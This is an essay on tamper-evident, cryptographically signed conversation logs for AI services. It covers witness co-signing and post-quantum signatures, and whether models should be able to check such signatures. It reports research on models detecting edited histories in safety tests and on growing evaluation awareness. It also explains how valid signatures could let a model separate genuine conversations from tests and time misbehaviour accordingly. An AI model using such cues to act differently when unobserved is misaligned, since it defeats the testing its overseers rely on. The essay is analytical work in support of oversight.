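A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, showing Ana three entries and the model only two. As Laurie explains in an earlier draft of the standard, people can detect this by comparing roots, but Ana and the model have no easy way to do so. Independent co-signers, often called witnesses, can do it for them. Each witness keeps the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the log has added entries without changing the earlier ones.

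Suppose there are five witnesses and the checker requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the operator can't get both versions signed unless some witness breaks the rule by signing both. If the checker required only two signatures, the operator could show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two others.

The witnesses should not all work for the developer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept by the same operator can reveal tampering, but users still have to trust that operator.

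The developer can publish only the roots, which reveal nothing about the conversations. But then strangers can't spot a false entry the way a website's owner can spot a false certificate. Ana could spot one if the service sent her the signed entry after each conversation. If the log later lacked that entry, her signed copy would be evidence against the developer.

### Records that have to last

A conversation record may matter for decades, longer than some signature schemes will stay secure. One precaution is to sign it with two schemes that rely on different mathematics. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends this, according to Biometric Update. The checker must require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, a forger would only have to break the weaker scheme.

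Ed25519 and SLH-DSA make a good pair. Ed25519 signatures are only 64 bytes, but a large quantum computer could forge them. SLH-DSA signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, and their security depends only on hash functions. The log already needs a secure hash function for its chain, so SLH-DSA adds few assumptions that could fail separately. To save space, the service could sign each entry with Ed25519 and add an SLH-DSA signature to an hourly checkpoint that covers every entry so far.

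The lattice results of November strengthened the case for hash-based signatures. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher quoted by The Block, said the results vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's plans to rely on hashes alone. He said the attack currently requires "galactic" resources but warned that such requirements have tended to fall. Drake was defending a choice his own project had already made, but his reasoning also applies to the developer's log.

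Larger keys help if attacks improve gradually. If a new attack halves the exponent in the number of steps needed, as happened to HAWK, a scheme with 256-bit security still has 128-bit security. Larger keys help much less against an attack like Shor's algorithm, because doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the number of steps the attack needs by only about eight.

The developer can also renew the log's protection before a scheme fails. Suppose she signed her records with Ed25519 alone until 2031. That year she signs the log's root with SLH-DSA and has an outside authority time-stamp it. In 2036 someone recovers the old Ed25519 key and forges a record dated 2028. Its signature passes, but the record isn't under the root from 2031, so the checker rejects it. The one new signature protects every entry already in the log.

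If the developer waits until after the key is broken to add the new signature, it will protect forgeries as well as genuine records. Biometric Update reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to move high-priority systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2031 and finish the move by 2035. The developer could use 2031 as her deadline.

If the hash function is weakening, the developer has to hash all the stored conversations with a new one before a forger can find a false conversation with the same hash as a genuine one. Once a forger can do that, signing the old root again doesn't help. The developer can't rehash deleted conversations, so their entries will eventually lose their value as evidence.

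### False and missing records

Like a single signature, a valid log doesn't show that the content is true. If Ana falsely says that her parcel never arrived, the log records her false statement unchanged.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tested defences for conversation histories on three families of models. Checks on the stored history caught all 126 alterations per model, with no false alarms. This is expected from comparing hashes, which cannot detect falsehoods that were in the history from the start. When the researchers split a false claim among several harmless-looking pieces, none of the defences flagged it.

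Even so, many services lack this basic protection. Giovanny and colleagues cite a survey in which 8 of 17 chatbot plugins, used on over 10,000 websites, sent conversation histories without an integrity check. Attackers who forged a history were three to eight times as likely to get their instructions followed.

A log also can't show that it is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The signed logs are identical, so no check of the log alone can determine which history happened. For the same reason, Ana's log can disprove the claim that she never approved a refund, but can't prove that claim.

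In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed a coding agent's software so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Omissions also happen by accident. An unaltered copy of SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

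As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record, written by separate software that sees the traffic between the agent's program and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of tests and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

The developer could use the AI company's stored copy of each request as her second record. In Hearsay, that copy matched the outside record exactly. She could use it to find a conversation that her service failed to log, but not one that bypassed both systems.

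### Whether to let the model check

A company could let people, but not the model, check the signed log. Few people have written about this exact proposal, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on testing models and on making honest offers to them.

Preventing forgery is a good reason to withhold an HMAC key from the model, because the key that checks tags also makes them. A public key can be shared without this risk, since checking signatures with it gives a forger no useful help. Even without the public key, a model could test a guess at a partly memorized private key against one genuine ECDSA signature, by calculating the nonce that the guess implies and checking whether that nonce produces the signature's r.

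Safety tests are a better reason for keeping the check from the model. Researchers often write words into a model's past replies and watch how it continues, for example after making it look as if the model has begun to sabotage its task. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model able to recognise such edits could hide its real behaviour.

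In tests, models could sometimes tell inserted text from their own. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified inserted text that contradicted its usual preferences as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, and it never labeled its own text as foreign. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of edits to its reasoning. It relied partly on clues that testers can remove, such as writing style and leftover formatting marks. Models almost never mentioned the edits unless asked, though a model might notice one without saying so.

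Models may also be getting more alert to tests in general. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model in one training run.

A signature check could give a model much better evidence than style of whether a history is genuine. Suppose half the histories it sees were invented for tests, and only genuine ones have valid signatures. If 95% of genuine histories are signed, an unsigned history has about a 95% chance of being a test. Testers could avoid this by signing invented histories too, but then a signature would no longer show the model, or anyone else, that a history is genuine.

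To prevent an agent from checking signatures, the company would have to remove them from everything the agent can read, because an agent that was only told not to check could still run a standard signature program itself. The company would also have to keep the log's entries private, or an agent with web access could look up its own history there.

The main argument for letting models check signed records comes from people who want AI companies to be able to make models offers they can believe. In the Redwood Research post that proposed the honesty string, Finnveden imagines telling a model that a copy of it has already agreed to a deal, then asking the model to honor its side of that deal. A signed record of the conversation with the copy would be useful evidence if the model had reason to trust the signer.

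In the forum discussion *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with*, a user who lets AI systems keep notes between conversations worries that the systems can't trust those notes, because he could edit them. His own signature wouldn't help, since he is the person the model has reason to doubt. One reply suggests signatures from several people who would be unlikely to conspire. Another suggests tying each note to a blockchain, so that faking an old date would require a huge amount of computation. But the model would still depend on tools and hardware that other people control.

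Models need better evidence of who is speaking to them. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models accepting a user's claim to be their developer when nothing outside the conversation supported it. The paper's remedy is to have outside software authorise tool use. Ordinary software could likewise reject altered records before the model sees them. The model then wouldn't need to see any signatures, and the developer could still run tests with invented histories.

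A company that also wants its model to trust some messages could sign only those. Forethought suggests something similar for its honesty tags, which the company would use rarely, so that a missing tag would be only weak evidence about whether a message is honest. In the earlier example, if only 1% of genuine histories had a signature, a missing one would raise the probability of a test from 50% to just over 50%. A model planning to misbehave could still wait for a signed message, knowing that it wasn't a test. The company should therefore sign messages only where the model can do little harm, for example when making it an offer in a conversation without tools.
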